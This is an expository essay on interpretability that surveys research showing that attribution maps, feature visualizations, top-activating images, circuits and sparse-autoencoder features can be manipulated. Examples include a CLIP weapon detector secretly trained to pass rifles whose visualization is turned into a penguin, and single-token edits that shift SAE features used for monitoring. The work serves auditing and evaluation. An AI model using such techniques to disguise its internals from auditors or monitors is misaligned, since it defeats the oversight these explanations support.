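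With images, one has to estimate these directions from examples. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. The colour photographs were too different from one another for that, so the researchers trained an additional network to estimate the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect estimating the directions to be even harder for large photographs. They also found that manipulating the restricted maps directly was considerably harder than manipulating ordinary ones.

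The remedy removes a real difference between F and G, one that would matter if x₂ were ever nonzero. Someone who wants to know how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations may care most about the directions that the remedy discards.

### Changing the image instead

An attribution map can also change even when the model doesn't. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images so that each image's attribution map matched one they had chosen. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a photograph of a cat. In another case, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

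The experiments covered six attribution methods, with 100 randomly chosen images for each. The manipulation changed the explanations but never the network's classification, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples, by contrast, change the network's answer.

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this largely to curvature. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If the surface is flat, moving along it doesn't change the gradient's direction. If it bends sharply, a short step can turn the gradient a long way. In networks with ReLU, these surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. Take a tiny network with the output

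y + 5 ReLU(x)

At the point x = −0.01, y = 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 1), so x seems not to matter. At x = 0.01, y = 0.95, the output is still 1, but the gradient is (5, 1), so x seems five times as important as y.

For networks with a smooth version of ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ × distance(p, q)

where p and q are two inputs with the same output, n is the gradient scaled to length one, and λ is the greatest curvature of the surface in that region. The distance is measured along the surface, so it can be large even for two images that look alike. The smooth function is softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. A smaller β rounds off the creases and lowers the limit on λ.

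This suggests defending against manipulation by replacing ReLU with softplus at a small β when computing the map. Doing so recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate, even for someone who knew about the smoothing. But a smoothed map explains a slightly different network from the one that gave the answer.

### Doughnuts for feathers

A feature visualization is meant to show what a unit responds to in general, while an attribution map concerns one input, so manipulating visualizations bears more directly on claims about a network's features. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They produced this failure and also the opposite one, described in their formal definition,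 in which two units behave differently but have the same picture.

The first method works because the image never looks like a photograph at any point in the visualization procedure, so a network can treat photographs and visualizations differently.

Geirhos and colleagues did this with a *fooling circuit* of six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Unit E is a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualization procedure. Units B and C act as gates, and unit A combines them. In simplified form:

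C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

B = ReLU(D − kE)

A = B + C

where k is larger than any activation. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A is the same as F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A is the same as D. If k is 100 and a photograph gives F a value of 8 and D a value of 1, then A is 8. If a synthetic image gives F and D those same values, A is 1. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut.

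The researchers built such a circuit for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and gave each unit the picture that belonged to the unit 100 places away. In another version, they replaced the doughnut unit with a filter that contained a fixed image of the Mona Lisa, which then appeared in the visualizations.

The classifier E classified 99.49 per cent of new images correctly. When all the pictures in the layer were false, the network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first choice is correct, fell from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. That is about 200 fewer correct answers on the 50,000 validation images, which Geirhos and colleagues attribute to E's occasional mistakes. They also report evidence that the network's behaviour stayed the same on images unlike the training data.

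The fooling circuit proves that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such units, because the researchers deliberately designed this one. Like G's gradient, the false picture does describe some of the network's behaviour, since unit A would respond to doughnuts in an image that E didn't recognise as a photograph.

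### Five hundred and twelve identical pictures

The second method needs no classifier. It uses *silent units*, which never activate on any image in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues noticed that visualizations activate units far more strongly than photographs do. To each unit in one layer of ResNet-50, they added an extra term with a strongly negative offset:

new activation = old activation + ReLU(s − c)

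Here s measures how well the image matches a pattern, and c is a threshold that s never reaches for a photograph. The pattern contains some of what the original unit responds to, so s crosses the threshold when the visualization procedure activates that unit strongly enough. Suppose s is at most 10 for photographs, and c is 11. The extra term is then 0 for every photograph. If a visualization raises s to 60, the term adds 49, and the added pattern mostly determines the rest of the picture.

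All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change. Each unit still processed photographs differently, so the pictures no longer showed how the units differed.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that nobody had manipulated and proved theorems about what feature visualizations can guarantee, which the next section discusses.

### No added parts

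Anyone who inspected the architecture of either network could find the added units. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by changing only the existing weights.

Visualization software usually starts from a predictable kind of noise. Between this noise and any target image there is a region that contains no photographs. Bareeva and colleagues retrained networks so that the chosen unit's activation rises steadily towards the target throughout this region:

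activation = constant − (γ/2) ‖t − q‖²

Here q is the current image, t is the target and γ is a positive number. The slope at q is γ(t − q), which points at the target. If the procedure takes steps of size ε, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, about half a per cent of the distance is left after 50 steps. The retraining also keeps the whole layer's activations on photographs close to their original values.

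This calculation covers only the simplest form of visualization, so the researchers also tested the method with the usual constraints that favour natural-looking images. In ResNet-50, they tried to make the picture for the wolf spider unit resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Its new picture had the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the photograph. When the researchers put more weight on the manipulation, the picture became only slightly more similar to the target, and accuracy fell to 71.52 per cent. With still more weight, the picture became less similar to the target and accuracy fell further.

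The control was therefore less complete than in the fooling circuit, but it was better in larger networks. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 networks of different widths and depths to classify small images, then changed the picture for each network's cat unit to a fish. The narrowest networks lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost 2 to 5 and generally matched the target better. One plausible reason is that larger networks have more capacity to memorise the target without changing how they process photographs.

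The method also works on directions in a model's activation space. Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and taught it to classify assault rifles as harmless. They then found the direction in CLIP that best corresponded to assault rifles. The picture for this direction originally showed a rifle, so an inspector could have noticed that the detector connected rifles with "not a weapon". After the manipulation, the picture showed a penguin.

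After the manipulation, the direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly, but its score for picking out penguins rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.62 (1 is perfect). The manipulation therefore slightly affected how the direction responded to real photographs too, so the penguin picture was not completely false.

### Replacing the top photographs

Retraining can also change which real photographs activate a unit most, as Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, they lowered each unit's activation on its ten top photographs, and photographs of other things took their places. In a second experiment, they raised the activations on 100 photographs of goldfish. Goldfish photographs then took some or all of the top places for many units in the layer. Accuracy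 fell by less than half a percentage point in both experiments.

These manipulations depend on a different kind of freedom from the earlier ones. A unit with new top photographs has changed its behaviour on the data themselves, but the network's final output stays nearly the same because the retrained weights compensate for the change.

To measure how much the units had changed, Nanfack and colleagues ranked many images by activation before and after retraining. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. In the goldfish experiment τ averaged 0.65, so about 83 per cent of pairs kept their order even though the top of the list was now misleading. In the other experiment it averaged 0.53. For some units it was close to 0, meaning the old and new rankings were almost unrelated.

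Accuracy is a poor test of whether a single unit has kept its role. Changing which photographs most activated one unit lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, but even removing a unit altogether lowered it by only 0.2 points. Experiments on whole layers are therefore more informative. The researchers also found little sign that the old behaviour had moved to other units in the layer.

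They then used a similar method to hide a bias. They selected 200 units with descriptions related to people and retrained AlexNet to make the units' activations differ less between images of men and women. For one unit, the gender balance of the top 30 photographs nearly doubled. But the network hardly became fairer. The gap between how often it recognised male and female baseball players fell only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

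### Looking further down the list

A false explanation that affects only the very top of a unit's range is easier to detect. Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking a suspicious picture against the photographs that activate the unit most. For the rifle direction, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after manipulation, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same. One Dalmatian had entered the list in first place, so someone who looked at only the top photograph would have been misled. In some of their other networks, the top nine photographs changed substantially, but sampling more widely from the top of the range often recovered the original concept.

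Wider sampling helped Bolukbasi and colleagues with BERT, and it would probably help with many of the goldfish units too, because most of the units' rankings were preserved. But it needs a suitable collection of photographs, and it may work less well on images unlike the network's training data.

Another possible check is to compare two kinds of explanation. In Nanfack and colleagues' experiments, the feature visualizations hardly changed when the top photographs did. One unit's visualization still suggested cats, although most of its top photographs showed goldfish. An inspector who saw both would have reason to be suspicious.

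This check can also fail. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduced ProxPulse, a method that changes both at once. It raises a unit's activation for a chosen photograph and for everything close to it, so that the ranking of photographs and the visualization procedure both lead to that photograph. AlexNet's accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point, but τ averaged −0.28 in its fourth convolutional layer, meaning that more pairs of images switched order than kept it. The units themselves had changed, so their new explanations were not simply false.

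ProxPulse had less effect on circuits, which the researchers found by keeping only the connections that contributed most to a unit. At least half of the important channels in each earlier layer were the same as before the manipulation. When the researchers kept just 30 per cent of the weights, the unit's original picture returned. They then designed a second method, CircuitBreaker, to change the scores that determine which connections count as important. CircuitBreaker largely replaced the circuit, while the unit at the end of it kept most of its behaviour and AlexNet kept its accuracy. It worked less well on several circuits at once.

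### One token and many features

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much changing a single token can alter which SAE features are active in three language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families (*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*).

They began with pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, that had few active features in common. They measured the overlap as

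overlap = (features among the k strongest for both texts) / k

They then replaced one token of the first text, or added one at the end, and searched for the token that most increased the overlap between the two texts' features. In one example, a single replacement doubled the overlap. In other tests, they tried to move the features as far as possible from the original ones, or to switch a chosen feature on or off. The manipulations worked in most settings without notably affecting the language model's own activations. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring models unless the features can be made more stable.

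The features can change when the activations hardly do because many SAEs have sharp cut-offs. If a feature switches on at a strength of 1 and its current strength is 0.99, a very small shift in the activations is enough to add it to the list. The overlap score exaggerates such changes because it counts a barely active feature as much as a very strong one. A score that took strength into account might show a smaller difference.

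The researchers also assume that changing one token changes a text's meaning only slightly. This is often reasonable, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and then some features should change. Still, if one odd token can activate a feature labelled "recipes" in a text about contracts, the label describes the feature's behaviour only on ordinary text.

These experiments differ in what the researchers altered and what they kept the same:

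| Experiment | What the researchers altered | What stayed the same, or nearly so | Which explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues | The model's weights | Outputs on the data | Attribution maps |
| Heo and colleagues | The model's weights | Overall accuracy | Attribution maps |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | The image | The model and its output for that image | The image's attribution map |
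| Geirhos and colleagues, fooling circuit | The architecture, by adding a circuit for each unit | Responses to photographs and accuracy | Feature visualizations |
| Geirhos and colleagues, silent units | The architecture, by adding a term to each unit | Responses to photographs and accuracy | Feature visualizations |
| Bareeva and colleagues | The model's weights | The architecture, accuracy and what the unit detects in photographs | Feature visualizations |
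| Nanfack and colleagues (2023) | The model's weights | Accuracy and most feature visualizations | Top-activating photographs |
| Nanfack and colleagues (2024) | The model's weights | Accuracy | Top-activating photographs, feature visualizations and circuits |
| Li and colleagues | One token of the text | The language model, the SAE and most of the model's activations | The list of active SAE features |

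## What does a manipulable explanation show about what a model represents?

A sceptic might conclude from these experiments that explanations do not tell us what a network represents. The argument could go like this:

1. Someone can change a unit's explanation while the unit's behaviour on the relevant inputs stays the same.
2. What the unit represents depends only on its behaviour on those inputs.
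3. So the explanation does not reveal what the unit represents.

If both premises are true, two units can represent the same thing and have completely different explanations. An explanation then wouldn't prove what a unit represents, but it could still be good evidence. Forged banknotes can fool a shopkeeper, but a note that looks genuine probably is, because most notes are. To establish that explanations are no evidence at all, the sceptic would also need to show that manipulated explanations are common, or that ordinary ones are no more reliable.

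### Does the behaviour stay the same?

"Behaviour" can refer to the network's output or to the unit's own activation, and the argument works only if the word means the same thing in both premises. If it means the output, premise 2 is false. The stairway-lamp networks P and Q give the same output for every setting of the switches, but only P has a neuron that counts how many switches are up. So experiments that kept only outputs or accuracy the same, such as those of Heo and colleagues, don't support the argument.

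If "behaviour" means the unit's activation, the best support for premise 1 comes from Geirhos and colleagues, whose altered units respond to photographs as the originals do. They also compared the altered and original networks on two further sets of photographs, one of 10,000 new images of the classes the networks had learned and one of 5,878 images of other things. The network with silent units gave the same answer as the original for every image. The network with fooling circuits did so for 99.5 per cent of the first set and 98.6 per cent of the second.

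The altered units must still differ from the originals on some images. The visualization procedure uses only a unit's activations and their gradients, so it would produce the same picture from the same starting noise for any two units that responded identically to every possible image. Premise 1 is therefore true only because the "relevant inputs" exclude the images on which the units differ. Excluding them is reasonable if we want to know how the network recognises feathers in photographs, but not how it might respond to very unusual images.

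Premise 2 fits Harding's view that representation is relative to a task and its inputs. Harding's use condition doesn't defeat the sceptic, because the parts of the network after the altered unit receive the same activations from photographs as before and can use them in the same way.

Someone who rejects the task-relative view could say that what the unit represents depends on its behaviour on every possible image. The altered unit would then represent "feathers in a photograph, or doughnuts in any other image". This description sounds as artificial as Goodman's "grue", but it is accurate, because the circuit contains a classifier for photographs and separate branches for feathers and doughnuts.

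### What a changed explanation can mean

Sometimes the method gives a wrong result for a model that hasn't changed. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite an experiment in which adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of saliency map but not the network's predictions. A model of ice-cream sales shows how this can happen:

sales = 5 × temperature in °C + 40 × hours of sunshine

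On a day with a temperature of 20 °C and 5 hours of sunshine, multiplying each input by its gradient gives a score of 100 for temperature and 200 for sunshine. To use kelvins instead, we add 273 to every temperature and subtract 5 × 273 from the model's output, where 5 is the gradient for temperature. The predictions are the same for every possible day, so the model depends on the weather exactly as before, but the score for temperature rises to 1,465. The scores therefore can't be a reliable guide to how much temperature matters.

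In other cases, such as the doughnut picture, the method correctly describes what the model does with unnatural inputs. The mistake is to infer from the picture that the unit responds to doughnuts in photographs. This case fits the sceptic's premises best of the three.

Finally, the manipulation may have changed what the unit represents. In the goldfish experiment by Nanfack and colleagues, for example, the units responded more strongly to goldfish after the manipulation. The new lists of top-activating photographs correctly showed what activated the units most, so they are weak evidence against using such photographs to explain units.

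Real manipulations can combine these cases. For example, Bareeva and colleagues made the picture for the rifle direction show a penguin, and also slightly changed how the direction responds to photographs.

One can tell the cases apart by comparing the original and altered units on a wide range of ordinary inputs and then on unusual ones. If the units differ on ordinary inputs, the representation has probably changed. If they differ only on unusual inputs, the new explanation may correctly describe how the altered units respond to those inputs. If they don't differ at all, the explanation method is at fault. An inspector who has only the altered model can't make this comparison.

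### How much evidence is left?

Suppose we want to know whether a unit responds to feathers in photographs, and we initially think it as likely as not. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a unit that responds to feathers gets a feather picture 90 per cent of the time, and a unit that doesn't gets one 5 per cent of the time. If the picture shows feathers, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of

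0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Now let m be the probability that someone forced the picture, in which case it shows feathers 90 per cent of the time whatever the unit responds to. A feather unit still gets a feather picture 90 per cent of the time. For other units, the probability rises to 0.05(1 − m) + 0.9m, so our confidence becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05(1 − m) + 0.9m)

If m is 0.1, this is 87 per cent. If m is 1, the picture is equally likely either way, so the figure stays at 50 per cent.

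Forgery does little to weaken these pictures as evidence if it is rare, but it is less likely to be rare when someone has a motive. A company has more reason to forge an innocent picture if the unit responds to something embarrassing. If companies forge the pictures of half of all such units, we can be only 65 per cent confident that an innocent picture is accurate.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company with something to hide may not need to target a particular explanation method, because explanations of a classifier's decisions are ambiguous enough for it to produce one that nobody can contest. We would then have to allow for companies selecting convenient explanations as well as forging them.

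If nobody has tampered with a network, m is 0, and how much a feather picture tells us about a unit depends on whether figures like 90 and 5 per cent are realistic. A method that produced a feather picture equally often for every kind of unit would be worthless even then. Tests on ordinary networks therefore matter more to the sceptic's argument than the constructed cases do.

### Visualizations in an ordinary network

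The fooling circuit sends photographs and visualizations along separate paths. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in an unmanipulated InceptionV1. They used the units of its last layer because each stands for a known class. If the visualization of the cat unit shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

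The researchers picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. At every layer, they compared activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

The visualizations' scores stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means that a cat visualization had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would. Low scores in the earliest layers might not matter, since a picture can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. But earlier research describes some of the later low-scoring layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should resemble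 photographs of cats in those layers.

The visualizations might have scored badly just because they are unusual images. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with the two other sets of photographs. Photographs of the same class in these sets were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

The test may still be too strict. In the largest layer, it compares 802,816 values, which cover every location in the image. A visualization that repeats a cat's eye all over the picture could therefore score badly even if the eye is right. The test can also be too lenient. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. The visualization for a unit that responds only to grass might then be a realistic picture of a cow on grass, which would pass the test.

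Visualizations do contain some information about ordinary units. Geirhos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), in which people saw visualizations for a unit and guessed which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, but they did better still when they saw example photographs that strongly activate the unit instead of visualizations.

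Part of the problem is also how the usual methods make the pictures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, had ResNet50 classify visualizations of its own classes. It put only 21 per cent of the pictures from a standard method in the right class, and 29 per cent of those from a newer one. Their own method adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have nearly the same distribution as they do for real photographs of the class, instead of maximising a unit's activation. ResNet50 put 99.9 per cent of these pictures in the right class. CLIP, a separate model not used to make them, recognised 67 per cent of them and 69 per cent of real photographs.

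But these pictures depend on the researchers' choice of photographs as well as on the network. If all the photographs of cows include grass, the picture probably will too. For units in the middle of a network, Görgün and colleagues use the image patches that activate the unit most, and Nanfack and colleagues showed that someone can change which images activate a unit most. To filter out backgrounds, the method also weights features by how relevant they are to the unit, but the attribution method that produces these weights may have faults too.

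### What the strongest activation leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualization could guarantee about how well we can predict a unit's activation on a new image. They assumed that the visualization procedure finds the images that activate the unit most and least, and that we know both activations.

We can always guess the midpoint between the two known activations and be wrong by at most half the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the visualizations guarantees a smaller error. For any unit and any prediction rule, there is another possible unit with the same visualizations, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range. Visualizations also can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

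This is true even of some linear units. Take two units with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

The units f and g both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 1), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

A known limit on how steeply the activation can change helps if it is strict enough. Suppose a unit has a single input, and its activation is 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. If the slope never exceeds 1.2, the activation at 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the slope can be as high as 2, the activation at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1.

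These worst-case results show that misleading alternatives exist, but not how often training produces them, which Geirhos and colleagues leave open. They also note that the theorems extend to top-activating photographs. Any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis, as with Goodman's emeralds, so this isn't a special reason to distrust pictures. Anyone who generalises from a picture assumes something about what kind of function the unit computes, and the theorems show how strong that assumption has to be.

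### Attribution maps that ignore the network

Researchers have been running similar tests on attribution maps for longer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that shows what a network has learned about its task should change a lot in both tests.

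The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no neural network. In the feather calculation, this corresponds to a picture that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

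Some maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input looked more convincing than they should have. The outline of a bird was still visible in them after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. The outline came from the photograph, because multiplying by the pixel values copies the image's structure into the map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. So the method can still be useful despite failing the original test, but success on one kind of image doesn't justify trusting it on another. Heap and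 colleagues applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders by comparing trained and random language models.

### When a score says little about behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two popular attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods are *complete*, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

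Completeness can hide what happens near the input we care about. Consider two models with a single input x:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Suppose the baseline is 0 and we want to explain the output at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. If the output were a loan applicant's chance of approval and the applicant could change x, someone who raised x because of its positive score would lower their chance under g.

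The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an input. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the same for the second. For complete and linear methods, and classes of models as flexible as neural networks,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

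Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

This is also a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues found much the same in ordinary trained networks. They tested explanation methods on ten networks for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Each method was used to tell whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. But the image tests concerned single pixels, and people usually interpret maps by looking at whole regions, so they may do better than these results suggest.

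Even a correct importance score may not support the inference people draw from it. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, many popular methods give importance to inputs that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly, and its gradient is as large for x₂ as for x₁. The model does use x₂, but only to cancel the noise, so it would be wrong to conclude that it uses x₂ as evidence of the signal.

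Maps can also differ between networks that do the same job equally well. *Signal or noise?* found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of networks trained with different random seeds to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Either the maps are unreliable, or the networks have learned to rely on different parts of the recording. We can't tell which from their similar accuracy, because two accurate networks can compute different functions.

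*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some disagreement between importance rankings is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. If two inputs always rise and fall together, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance must then differ between the models. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or leave the two inputs unranked. This is a problem for anyone using the ranking to learn which input matters in the world, but less of a problem for someone studying one particular network, because the difference between the rankings reflects a real difference between the models.

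### What restores the inference

All this weakens the evidence for any feature basis that rests mainly on pictures or maps, but it doesn't show that a network has no true set of features. Geirhos and colleagues could call the doughnut picture misleading only because they knew what the unit does with photographs, so there was a fact about the unit that the picture failed to reveal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats underdetermination as normal in reasoning from finite evidence, and recommends describing all the answers that fit equally well and working out what further evidence would narrow them down. Four things can strengthen the inference from an explanation to what a model represents.

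One safeguard is to know where the model came from. Researchers who trained a network, or can check its weights against a trusted copy, have less reason to suspect a forced explanation. In the feather example, reducing m from 10 to 1 per cent raises our confidence from 87 to 94 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations are not a reliable tool for an outside auditor who did not train the model. But knowing the model's origin doesn't help with the faults that appear in ordinary networks.

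Testing predictions about new inputs helps with both problems. If the doughnut picture were a good guide to the unit, photographs of doughnuts would activate it strongly, and a handful of photographs would be enough to show that they don't. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. For attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly propose running the model many times on altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels, with a success rate above 90 per cent and no false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change, because otherwise the model could respond sharply somewhere between the tested inputs.

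Agreement between methods also increases confidence, if the methods don't fail together. Suppose the top-activating photographs also show feathers and are as reliable as the picture. If each explanation has an independent 10 per cent risk of forgery, confidence rises to 98 per cent. If a single manipulation would forge both, confidence is only 90 per cent, hardly more than the 87 per cent from the picture alone. A shared failure is realistic because ProxPulse changed visualizations and top-activating photographs at the same time.

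Schuster and Boge therefore ask for more than agreement between methods. Different methods should give the same explanation for the same model, but different explanations for different models. Each method should also give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. Two methods that both behave like edge detectors would agree but fail the other tests. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that failing these tests undermines trust. It is still unclear how strongly passing them correlates with being correct.

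The remaining option is to restrict how steeply a model's responses can change. With a strict enough limit, a visualization would guarantee something about the model's responses to other images, much as assuming sparsity makes a dictionary unique in the theorems of Peng and colleagues. But a moderate limit may not be enough. Geirhos and colleagues tried their manipulations on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which should make its responses less steep. A classifier could still tell visualizations from photographs 99.2 per cent of the time, so a fooling circuit would work. Silent units again made the visualizations in a layer nearly identical, and accuracy fell by only 0.14 percentage points.

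Some early evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to explain. For 84 units of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the visualization procedure changed direction in its first steps, which indicates how far the unit is from linear. People tended to find units with smaller changes easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no such relationship. It is not yet clear how simple units would have to be for their visualizations to be trustworthy, or how much accuracy a network would lose if its units were that simple.

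## Can interventions on the network settle what it represents?

Pictures, lists of top-activating inputs and written descriptions mostly show what makes a unit active, not what its activation does to the rest of the network. To find that out, researchers can overwrite the activation, leave everything before it unchanged, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the change can't be a coincidence in the data, because the researchers caused it.

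*Ablation* replaces an activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. *Patching* replaces it with its value on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this sentence and stores the activations of one part, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that part probably carries information about the landmark or its city. Ablating the same part would reveal less. If "Paris" became less likely, we would know that the prediction depends on this part, but the part might supply something used in every prediction.

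### Many explanations of one tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined whether tests of this kind rule out all but one explanation. The researchers trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit in it.

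They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer on all the test data. For each of these, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as "at least one switch is up", that fitted the activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

This total overstates the problem for interventions, because the labels only had to fit the activations the researchers observed. Some of the labels also differ only in what they leave out. Suppose lamp network P had two copies of neuron A, each with half the weight. Each copy would output 0, 1 or 2, the number of switches that are up. If every label must have two values, we can label both copies "at least one switch is up", or label either one "both switches are up" and the other "at least one switch is up". That makes three interpretations, but in all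 three each copy counts the switches that are up.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They patched each group with activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of patches for which it did is the *interchange accuracy*. They found 159 ways to assign intermediate results to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This is stronger evidence that interventions can leave several possible explanations, since all of these assignments passed the same causal test.

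Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. But when the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A network that does more with the same neurons may have fewer possible explanations.

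### Different circuits in a language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". This task, called *indirect object identification*, is a standard test for methods that search for circuits. A circuit here is a set of edges, each carrying the output of one attention head or MLP block to a later one. The researchers found one circuit, then searched for another while penalizing the reuse of edges from the first. They tested each circuit by setting the signals on all other edges to zero.

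The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of roughly 32,500, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5 and 11 per cent.

Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the names task with this penalty, but those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. Three edges, which form a path from the input through one MLP block and one attention head to the output, were enough for 86.7 per cent. So the 20 circuits may be the same small core with different edges added, rather than 20 separate mechanisms.

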